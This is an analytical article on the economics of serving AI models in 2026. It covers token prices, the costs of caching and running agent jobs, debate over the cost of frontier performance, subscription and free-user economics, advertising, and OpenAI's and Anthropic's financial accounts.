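| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna (short prompts) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

The Sol prices come from *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so the matching prices seem to result from competition and are weak evidence of what either company spends on serving its models.

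The cheapest models have had the steepest price cuts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by 80% to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and attributed both cuts to efficiency gains. GPT-6 Luna then launched at about half the reduced Luna price. So the input price of OpenAI's smallest model fell tenfold within months, while the price of its largest fell by a fifth.

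Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, and planned to charge $3 and $15 from September. On 10 August it made the introductory price permanent. It gave no reason, but the decision came less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts.

Even this saving was smaller than it looked. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, pointed out that Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, from the same text. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens, but text that made up a million tokens on Sonnet 4.6 costs about $2.60 on Sonnet 5, which is about 13% cheaper rather than 33%. If the September increase had gone ahead, Sonnet 5's list price would have matched Sonnet 4.6's, but the same text would have cost about 30% more.

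### An agent's bill

List prices matter less for agents than for people who ask single questions, because an agent uses most of its tokens to reread the history of its job. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, agents sent 79% of all tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to fix a fault in some software, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its history, such as files it has opened, test results and its own notes. At step 1 it reads 2,000 tokens, at step 2 it reads 4,000, and at step 100 it reads 200,000. The total is

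$$2{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 10{,}100{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

At Claude Opus 5.5's rate of $4 per million input tokens, the reading would cost $40.40. If the agent also writes 50,000 tokens, the output adds $1.00 at $20 per million, bringing the total to $41.40.

Prompt caching cuts this by about 90%. Anthropic charges $5 per million to store new text in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reread it. The bill becomes:

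- storing 200,000 new tokens: $1.00
- rereading 9,900,000 tokens: $1.98
- writing 50,000 tokens: $1.00
- total: $3.98

Rereading is still the largest item, and it grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that takes 200 steps, with its history growing at the same rate, rereads 39.8 million tokens and costs $11.96, three times as much as an agent that takes half as many steps. Interruptions are also expensive. If a slow test keeps the agent waiting until the cache expires, storing a 150,000-token history again costs $0.75, compared with $0.03 to reread it from the cache.

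Here is the same job on the other current Claude models, assuming that each takes the same steps and writes the same amount:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $82.80 | $5.98 |
| Opus 5.5 | $41.40 | $3.98 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $20.70 | $1.99 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $4.11 | $0.55 |

Fable's list price is twice Opus's, but this job costs only 50% more on Fable because rereading costs the same on both. Haiku's price advantage is smaller than its list price suggests because Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which happens halfway through this job.

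The price of rereading cached text has also fallen much faster than the list price. Fable 5 launched with a 90% discount on cached text, so rereading cost $1.00 per million tokens, and the job would have cost $14.90 in June. By November the same job cost $5.98, a fall of 60%, while the list price fell by 20%, so most of this year's price cut for agents does not show up in the list price.

Large tests follow the same pattern as the example. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million across nine benchmarks, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The reading would have cost about $226,000 at the full input price, but under $6,000 if every token had come from the cache.

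### Why average prices fell faster than list prices

Market indexes combine all of these changes. The one that news reports cite most often, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, is a daily blended rate in dollars per million tokens across frontier and open-weight providers. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* gives a peak of about $2.07 in May 2026 and a rate of $0.97 on 31 August, which is a fall of 53% rather than the almost 60% in its title. CFi.CN's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026) ("LLM spending index falls 7% in a week") puts the index at $0.89 in early November.

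No frontier model became 57% cheaper between May and November, so part of the index's fall must reflect a change in what buyers bought. Enterprise DNA attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the first decline in June to a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the "everyday" AI that everyone else uses. In the week the index stood at $0.89, the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic.

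OpenRouter's average price per token fell even further, by 83% between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Agents probably explain part of this too. In the Opus example, the agent's 10.15 million tokens cost $3.98, or 39 cents per million, even though the cheapest uncached Opus tokens cost ten times that. As agents came to dominate use of the platform, the average price would have fallen even if every list price had stayed the same.

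These indexes are therefore poor measures of what a given ability costs, and worse measures of what the best model costs. They are more useful for studying how buyers respond to prices.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of frontier performance

If each new level of ability takes far more computing per task, falling token prices won't stop the best models from becoming too expensive for most work. Ord has made the most detailed case that this is happening.

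In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt problems with checkable answers and adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compares two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times more computing for inference, when the model answers questions, raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning. In the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that increases of this size will soon be impractical. Most further gains from this kind of training would then require models to reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use.

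The other part concerns what agents already cost. METR, which tests AI agents on long tasks, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half of the time, measured by how long skilled people take. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of a task at the time horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. METR had published a chart of the time horizons that several models reached at different budgets. On the chart's logarithmic axes, any constant hourly rate is a straight line, so the cheapest rate for each model is the line that just touches its curve. Beyond the point where they touch, each extra dollar adds less to the time horizon.

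At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to lag increasingly far behind METR's headline trend.

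Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR seems to have estimated the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model. Those reasoning models have the highest hourly rates, so much of the apparent trend depends on them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, replies to both essays. Denain agrees that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that someone has to pay for those outputs on every use. But Ord compares only models that were the best available when they came out, so the comparison can't show how quickly the same performance gets cheaper afterwards. Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve 27% of them, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2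 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more than three times as much, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of four or five a year.

Denain estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the optimistic end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two. Denain also doubts the 10,000 figure, because it comes from a few points on a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis, and because better training methods can make the curve steeper.

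The figure of 5 to 10 may be too optimistic. Denain notes that models below some minimum size probably can't be good general agents, and that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. FrontierMath is also only one benchmark.

The two arguments are mostly about different things, and data from Gundlach and colleagues support both. The price of reaching a fixed score fell quickly, but the cost of running a benchmark on the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Their explanation is that token use can grow faster than token prices fall. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times more of them, the best score costs 10 times more than before. Their estimate for the frontier comes from only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks, so the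 rate is very uncertain.

It is possible to combine the two rates. Suppose the cost of a task on the best model grows by a factor $g$ each year, and the cost of any ability then falls by a factor $d$ each year after it first appears. Take a buyer who can afford the best model today and whose budget per task never grows. An ability that arrives in $s$ years will cost $g^s$ times the budget, and will come within budget after a further wait $w$, when $g^s / d^w = 1$. This gives

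$$w = s\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln d},$$

so what the buyer can afford improves at a fraction $\ln d / (\ln d + \ln g)$ of the frontier's pace. With $d$ between 5 and 10 and $g = 3$, the fraction is 59% to 68%. With $g = 18$ it is only 36% to 44%.

The measured gap was smaller. Frontier scores improved faster than scores at a fixed price, by 48% on GPQA Diamond, 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on the AIME, so buyers with fixed budgets got between two thirds and nine tenths of the frontier's progress. This evidence suggests that cost delays access to new abilities and that the delay gradually lengthens. It supports Denain's point that a given cost burden is temporary more than the idea that the best models are moving beyond ordinary budgets.

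### Agents compared with wages

Whether an agent is affordable depends on what the same work would cost if a person did it. If a task takes a person ten hours instead of one, the agent can cost ten times as much in tokens and be just as competitive.

METR also publishes token counts for individual runs, which suggest that Ord's hourly rates are much too high. The budget on METR's chart is a ceiling that applies to every task. A high ceiling lets a model succeed on a few very long tasks, which raises its time horizon, but most runs cost far less than the ceiling. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a ceiling of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Dividing the ceiling by the horizon therefore overstates the hourly cost of most runs.

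At list prices, successful runs near each model's time horizon have typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend across successive frontier models. Limiting agents to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months. The figures somewhat favour the agents, because a model is more likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for it. They also cover tasks where success is easy to check.

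The newest models can cost a good deal more than $1.29. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent's change to real open-source software is good enough to accept. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the average cost of a task at several settings for how much effort the model puts in:

| Model and effort | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $6.72 |
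| Opus 5.5, maximum | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, maximum | $44.70 |

Fable at high effort scored almost the same as Opus at maximum effort for about half the money, even though Fable's list price is twice as high. Fable scored lower at maximum effort than at the setting just below it. A buyer who always picks the highest setting could pay nearly seven times as much as one who picks high effort. OpenAI is also trying to cut the cost of tasks by using fewer tokens, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

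Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest score of 74 models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine benchmarks. It also had the highest cost of 73 models, at $26.54 per task. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, that would pay for 13 minutes of an engineer's time. At this setting, the model is cheap for work that takes an expert several hours, but few businesses would use it for work that takes ten minutes, because the expert would cost less.

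The bill for tokens is also only part of the cost, because agents fail and people have to check what they produce. If an attempt costs $c$ in tokens and $h$ in checking, and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of one finished task is

$$\frac{c + h}{p},$$

assuming that the checker spots every failure and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Take $c$ as $6.72, the cost of Fable at high effort, and suppose that it succeeds half of the time and that an engineer on $120 an hour needs 15 minutes to review each attempt. A finished task then costs ($6.72 + $30) / 0.5 = $73. Halving the price of tokens would save only 9%. If tokens were free, the task would still cost $60, as much as paying the engineer to do half an hour's work. If Fable succeeded 90% of the time, the cost would fall to $41 at today's prices.

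## Subscriptions and free users

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, rather than a price per token, so the provider bears the cost of every extra request. That gives it a reason to cap how much people use a model or to steer them to a cheaper one.

### Pooling light and heavy users

A flat fee works like a gym membership, where people who rarely come help pay for those who come every day. Let $F$ be the monthly fee, $V$ the list price of all the tokens the plan allows in a month, and $m$ the gross margin the provider earns at list prices. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs the provider $(1-m)V$. The plan breaks even when the average subscriber uses this fraction of the allowance:

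$$u^* = \frac{F}{(1-m)V}.$$

Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and a subscriber who uses the full allowance costs $2,000 to serve. The plan breaks even if subscribers use 10% of their allowance on average. If 95 of 100 subscribers use 3% and the other 5 use all of it, they pay $20,000 and cost $15,700 to serve. If five of the light users start using their full allowance, the cost rises to $25,400 and the plan loses money.

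Before agents, few people could use that much, because somebody had to type each question and read each answer. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, the document summary from the first example costs 5.6 cents and the 100-step agent job costs $3.98, about 70 times as much. According to TechSpot, agents use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt, but most of those tokens are cached text that the agent rereads at a low price. To use $800 worth of Opus in a month, somebody would have to request about 480 summaries a day. A programmer would reach $800 with nine agent jobs per working day, and can run several at once or leave them running overnight.

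A generous plan also attracts the customers who cost the most to serve. The further its fee is below the list price of the usage it includes, the more a heavy user saves by subscribing instead of paying by the token.

### The SemiAnalysis test

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis measured the allowances by buying every paid plan that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to individuals and running long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly limit. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at pay-as-you-go rates, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. The usual rule of thumb was that a $200 plan gave at most about $2,000 of use a month. SemiAnalysis found a maximum of about $14,000 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro 20x and $8,000 for Anthropic's Claude Max 20x, both $200 plans.

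OpenAI does not lose $13,800 on such a subscriber, because list prices include its profit. If its gross margin at list prices is 50%, the $14,000 of tokens costs $7,000 to serve, and the plan breaks even when the average subscriber uses 2.9% of the maximum. At a margin of 85%, about what DeepSeek would have earned in 2025 if it had charged R1's list price for every token, the break-even point is 9.5%. The same calculation for both plans gives:

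| Gross margin at list prices | ChatGPT Pro 20x: cost of full use | Break-even use | Claude Max 20x: cost of full use | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7,000 | 2.9% | $4,000 | 5.0% |
| 75% | $3,500 | 5.7% | $2,000 | 10.0% |
| 85% | $2,100 | 9.5% | $1,200 | 16.7% |

SemiAnalysis put the break-even points at 5.7% for OpenAI's plan and about 10% for Anthropic's. Both figures match the 75% row, so SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed the same margin for the two companies. Tom's Guide describes Anthropic as better cushioned, but on these numbers the whole difference comes from Anthropic's smaller allowance, so it isn't evidence that Claude is cheaper to serve.

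Subscribers on the cheaper plans can use a larger share of their allowance before the company loses money. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* puts the break-even point at 11.4% of the allowance for ChatGPT Plus and Pro 5x, and 20% for Claude Pro and Max 5x. The top plans, which suit heavy users best, break even at half those levels, because moving from a 5x plan to a 20x plan doubles the fee, from $100 to $200, but quadruples the allowance.

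The test measured the most usage the plans allow, which is little evidence of how much people actually use. Tom's Guide reports that the typical subscriber stays well below the break-even point but gives no average, and without one nobody outside the companies can tell whether the plans make money. The dollar figures also depend on how much cached text the tasks reread. The test does establish that a subscriber who uses a top plan to its limit costs the company more than the fee at any plausible margin. Even at an 85% margin, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber at the limit costs ten times what they pay.

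### Limits, extra charges and metering

If heavy users cost too much, a provider can reduce the allowance, charge more, or move those users out of the subscription pool. OpenAI and Anthropic tried all three in 2026.

The weekly limit sets how much subscribers can use, and a five-hour limit controls how quickly they can use it. This spreads demand over the day and stops anyone from running a week's worth of agents in an afternoon. OpenAI dropped its five-hour limit for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the summer, then restored it in late August for Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer office tasks. The AI Downside's *Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments* (2026) collected complaints from that week. One programmer wrote that the cap had stopped a project halfway and forced an upgrade. Others objected less to the limits than to their unpredictability. One user had been saving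 80% of the weekly allowance for later, and an early reset erased the benefit.

OpenAI then reduced the allowance for new subscribers to its $200 plan without changing the price. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says the change is "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". Existing subscribers kept the old allowance until 29 October. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same job, the smaller allowance may cover as much work as the old one. If they don't, subscribers get less work for the same fee. Either way, the $14,000 figure from June is probably out of date.

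At the same time, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan with a very fast mode called Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. The higher rate is reasonable because the cost per token rises steeply with speed.

Anthropic has gone further in separating use by people from automated use. In April it barred OpenClaw, an outside tool that runs agents, from Claude subscriptions. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," wrote Boris Cherny, the head of the coding agent Claude Code, in a post that Tangermann quotes. According to an article on DEV Community (2026), a site where programmers publish, Anthropic planned a similar separation for all automated use from 15 June. Subscriptions would still cover chatting with Claude or working with Claude Code in a terminal, but scripts and third-party agents would draw on a separate monthly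 credit at full list prices.

The plan treated use by a person at the keyboard differently from use by a script. This distinction makes sense because a person's attention limits how many tokens they can use, which does not apply to scripts.

The newest models raise the same problem. Anthropic reportedly planned to include Claude Fable 5 in its paid plans only until 22 June, then require subscribers to buy credits unless it had enough computing capacity to keep the model in. The change was never properly tested, because Anthropic suspended the model days after launch, when the US government intervened over national security and exports. By November, anyone on a paid Claude plan could use its successor, Fable 5.2, so the expected split between subscription models and pay-per-token models had not fully happened.

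For large companies, the flat fee has mostly become a charge for access, with use billed separately. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes an enterprise plan that starts at $20 per employee per month and then bills all use at the rates developers pay. OpenAI's rate card for business customers on token-based contracts prices even ordinary chat messages by token and model.

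A reader of Tom's Hardware described a similar experience after GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switched to token-based pricing. A $10 credit that had once felt unlimited ran out within five hours of work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reader moved to DeepSeek V4 and used 305 million tokens over the next 20 hours for about $3.50. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how charging by usage can push someone to a cheaper model without reducing how much they use AI.

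Usage limits are less of an obstacle if subscribers can pay to go past them. OpenAI sells credits that let subscribers keep using Codex, ChatGPT Work and its tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint after their allowance runs out. This suggests that use of those products is limited more by serving cost than by a shortage of chips. But credits don't cover every model in ChatGPT. Limits there do reduce use of the best models, because subscribers who use up their allowance for a model in ordinary chat may have to wait or switch to another one, even if they would pay more.

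Forecasts differ on how long flat fees will last. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst predicted that Anthropic would drop subscriptions because customers' use had shifted towards agents. SemiAnalysis expects models as good as Claude Opus 4.8 to become profitable to offer for about $20 a month, while the most advanced models increasingly require payment by the token. The SemiAnalysis forecast fits the evidence better. OpenAI was adding flat-fee plans as recently as September, and the price of a fixed level of ability has been falling fast enough that a subscription could plausibly include the best model from a year earlier.

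### What free users cost

Free users pay no fees toward the cost of serving them. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that cost for OpenAI from press reports about the company's finances. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. That leaves around $4 billion, or 40% to 50% of the total, for free users.

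The cost per person is small. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so $4 billion comes to about $4.40 per user for the year. The true figure for a free user is somewhat higher, because some of those users were paying and there were fewer users earlier in the year.

What $4.40 buys depends almost entirely on the model. At list prices, it covers about 40 document summaries of the kind priced earlier on Claude Fable 5.2, or about 3,100 on GPT-6 Luna. Providers pay less than list price, but the ratio between the models matters more. A company can afford to give a billion people a small model to use every day. The same money would give each of them about one question every nine days on a frontier model.

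The usual justification for this expense is that it is marketing. People try ChatGPT, get used to it, and some later pay or bring it to work. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI may count it as marketing in its accounts. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the company spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, nearly double its spending in all of 2024. The same outlet had earlier put the 2024 figure at only $300 million. The two reports are consistent if the larger figures include the computing for free users and the $300 million does not. This is a sensible inference, but it relies on leaked numbers. A company's gross margin looks better if it counts the cost of free users as marketing.

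OpenAI's spending on free users was fairly ordinary if counted as marketing. It came to around 31% of the company's 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues note that Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow spend 27% to 35% of their revenue on sales and marketing. They put OpenAI's other marketing costs at roughly a further tenth of its revenue.

A free user who never subscribes costs money every year, and more if they start giving the model longer tasks, whereas an advertising campaign ends when the company stops paying for it. To recover $4 billion from subscriptions alone, OpenAI would need about 17 million people to pay for a year of a $20-a-month plan, before counting the cost of serving them.

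### Advertising

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who will never subscribe. The company began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and shows them to free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising revenue from tens of thousands of advertisers had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and presented the ads as a way to keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion weekly users. By early December the rate had reached $3 billion, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

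The $3 billion figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The pre-holiday rate of $2 billion is a safer guide to an ordinary month. It is also the bottom of the range Sevilla and colleagues projected in January, which was $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users.

At $2 billion a year, advertising would pay for about half of what free users cost in 2025, and at $3 billion about three quarters. The cost in 2026 may be quite different, since OpenAI has more users but its small models have become much cheaper. Advertising revenue also depends on advertisers continuing to buy. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that, just before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying publicly that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT. Revenue at least doubled over the next three months, so either the results improved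 or many advertisers were willing to experiment without them.

Even if advertising pays for free chat, it won't cover agents too. A total of $2 billion to $3 billion a year spread over a billion people is $2 to $3 each, which is less than the cost of a single 100-step job on Claude Opus 5.5 at list prices. A search engine or chatbot can show an advertisement with each query, but an agent that works alone for an hour uses far more computing while nobody is looking at the screen. Free users are therefore likely to get chat with efficient models well before they get much agent work from the best ones.

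### How OpenAI and Anthropic differ

Anthropic relies much less on flat fees. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue ($26.3 billion) came from customers who paid for what they used and 21% ($6.9 billion) came from subscriptions, according to Sacra. Over the twelve months to September, the roughly 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 each accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers made up the rest.

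This protects Anthropic from the pooling problem, because a business that runs ten times as many agents pays roughly ten times as much. It also makes revenue depend directly on token prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Customers must therefore have bought many more tokens, more expensive ones, or both.

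MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites an Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, so paying customers or investors have to cover the cost of serving free users. That gives Anthropic less reason to pursue a mass audience, although Claude's small share may be due as much to ChatGPT's head start.

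OpenAI has taken on the larger burden. It projects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, from subscriptions, business contracts, developers and advertising, and it serves more than a billion people a week. Another billion free users, at the 2025 cost per user, would add about $4.4 billion a year to its computing bill. OpenAI could cover that from its revenue, especially if the new users also saw advertisements. Giving them all the largest model, which is priced at 80 times as much per token as the smallest, would be much harder to afford.

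## What the laboratories' accounts show

If AI companies sell tokens for less than they cost to serve, each new customer adds to their losses, and use can grow only while investors keep covering them. If they sell above cost, their losses must come from something else, such as research. A company's total loss doesn't show which is true, because it combines the cost of serving with every other expense.

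### One company, five answers

Arguments about whether AI companies make money often go wrong because people use different measures of profit:

- The margin on paid inference subtracts only the computing used to serve paying customers.
- The gross margin subtracts the other direct costs too, usually but not always including computing for free users.
- The operating margin also subtracts salaries, marketing, offices and research.
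- Profit over a model's life is what the model earns after serving costs, from its release until a newer one replaces it, minus what the developer spent to create it.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how far apart these can be. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from the company's audited documents, which the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion. The table subtracts each group of costs from this in turn, starting with the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing for paying users.

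| Costs subtracted so far | Left over | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users ($4.5 billion) | $8.6 billion | 66% |
| Everything under "cost of revenue" ($7.5 billion) | $5.6 billion | 43% |
| Also marketing ($5.73 billion) and administration ($1.57 billion) | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Also research and development ($19.18 billion) | −$20.9 billion | −160% |
| Also revaluations and other financial items | −$38.5 billion | −295% |

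Supporters and critics of OpenAI can quote margins as far apart as 66% and −295% for the same year. The −295% figure is the least informative about the business, because most of the drop comes from a charge that involved no payment. OpenAI recorded this $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants in the year it became a for-profit company.

OpenAI's gross margin is uncertain. The Information reported that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of the company's forecast of 46%, because cloud server costs grew faster than revenue. The audited figures imply that it rose from 28% to 43%, so the two series must count different costs.

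One possible explanation is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%, which would have been $2.6 billion in 2025. If the audited cost of revenue includes that share, $4.9 billion remains for computing and other direct costs, close to the $4.5 billion reported for paying users. The computing for free users would then be counted as marketing. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier that year, billed it only $527 million under marketing, so other suppliers would have had to serve most of the free users. Under either set of figures, OpenAI's revenue exceeded the cost of serving its users.

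### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both suggested that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Suppose a model costs $R$ to develop and earns a gross profit of $mR$ over its life, while its successor, under development at the same time, costs $gR$. The company's result for the period is

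$$mR - gR = (m - g)R.$$

A model pays for itself if it earns more than it cost, but the company still reports a loss if the successor costs more than the model earns. For example, if a hypothetical model costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion while its successor costs $4 billion, the company reports a $2 billion loss. It would report the same loss if the model had earned only $0.5 billion and the successor had cost $2.5 billion. An annual loss therefore doesn't show whether the executives are right that their models pay for themselves.

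Sevilla and colleagues tried to test the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for single models, so they studied everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models, and called this the GPT-5 bundle. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising the estimate for inference and no longer counting computing for free users as marketing. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which reviewed the study.

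They estimated each item as follows:

- **Revenue, $6.1 billion.** OpenAI had its first month above $1 billion in July and ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month. The study assumes steady exponential growth between the two.
- **Inference, $4.3 billion.** The reported gross margin of 33% implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. The study gives the bundle a share in proportion to its revenue, or $4.1 billion, and adds $0.2 billion for other servers and networking.
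- **Staff, $1.2 billion.** This assumes that 40% of staff costs went on running models rather than research, matching the split of computing. About $1 billion of it is stock.
- **Marketing, $0.5 billion.** This scales up a reported 2024 figure of $300 million in line with revenue.
- **Offices, legal and administration, $0.2 billion.**

Subtracting inference costs alone from revenue leaves about $1.8 billion, a gross margin of 30%, while software companies typically earn 60% to 80%. Subtracting the remaining costs leaves about zero, and paying Microsoft its share of revenue, about $1.2 billion, results in a loss.

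The study then varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges. The gross margin had a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. The operating margin before research had a median of −5% and an interval of −30% to 10%. The largest uncertainties were how much of the staff cost belongs to running models, how much OpenAI spent on marketing late in the year, and the revenue. Leaving out the stock would raise the central estimate of the operating margin to about 15%.

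The study gets its 30% gross margin by subtracting a small extra cost from the leaked 33% margin reported by The Information, so the figure is not independent evidence that serving was profitable. The study's own contribution is the comparison with research spending.

For that comparison, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development that year, so the four months before GPT-5's release cost about $5 billion. GPT-5's gross profit of about $2 billion covered 40% of that. At the same monthly gross profit, the bundle would have needed about six more months to recover the rest, but rivals had already caught up, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably passing GPT-5's base model within three months.

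The choice of four months is arbitrary, as the study acknowledges. OpenAI also used research from before April to build GPT-5, and counting it would make the shortfall larger. Some of the work done between April and August probably went into later models, and excluding it would make the shortfall smaller. The bundle's revenue also includes income from older models that OpenAI had already paid to develop. The study therefore shows only that four months of OpenAI's gross profit didn't cover the cost of the previous four months of research, not that GPT-5 lost money.

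The shortfall looks worse in the audited accounts, which show that research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, not $15 billion. Four months of that spending would come to about $6.4 billion.

### Anthropic's 2026 filings

Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public, is a more reliable source than leaks. The first version, filed in October 2026, covered the period to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

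The filing doesn't give a gross margin. It does give total spending on computing and infrastructure, which Anthropic compares with revenue in a ratio it calls compute efficiency. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported the ratios for late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra gives the third quarter and the nine-month totals. The remaining entries in this table follow from those figures by arithmetic:

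| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Revenue left after all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 | −45% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because the spending covers training runs, researchers' experiments and free users as well as customers' requests. The last column is therefore a lower limit on the margin on serving customers. If Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers in the third quarter, it would have kept 42% of its revenue after paying for them. If it used some of those chips for research, serving cost less and the margin on it was higher.

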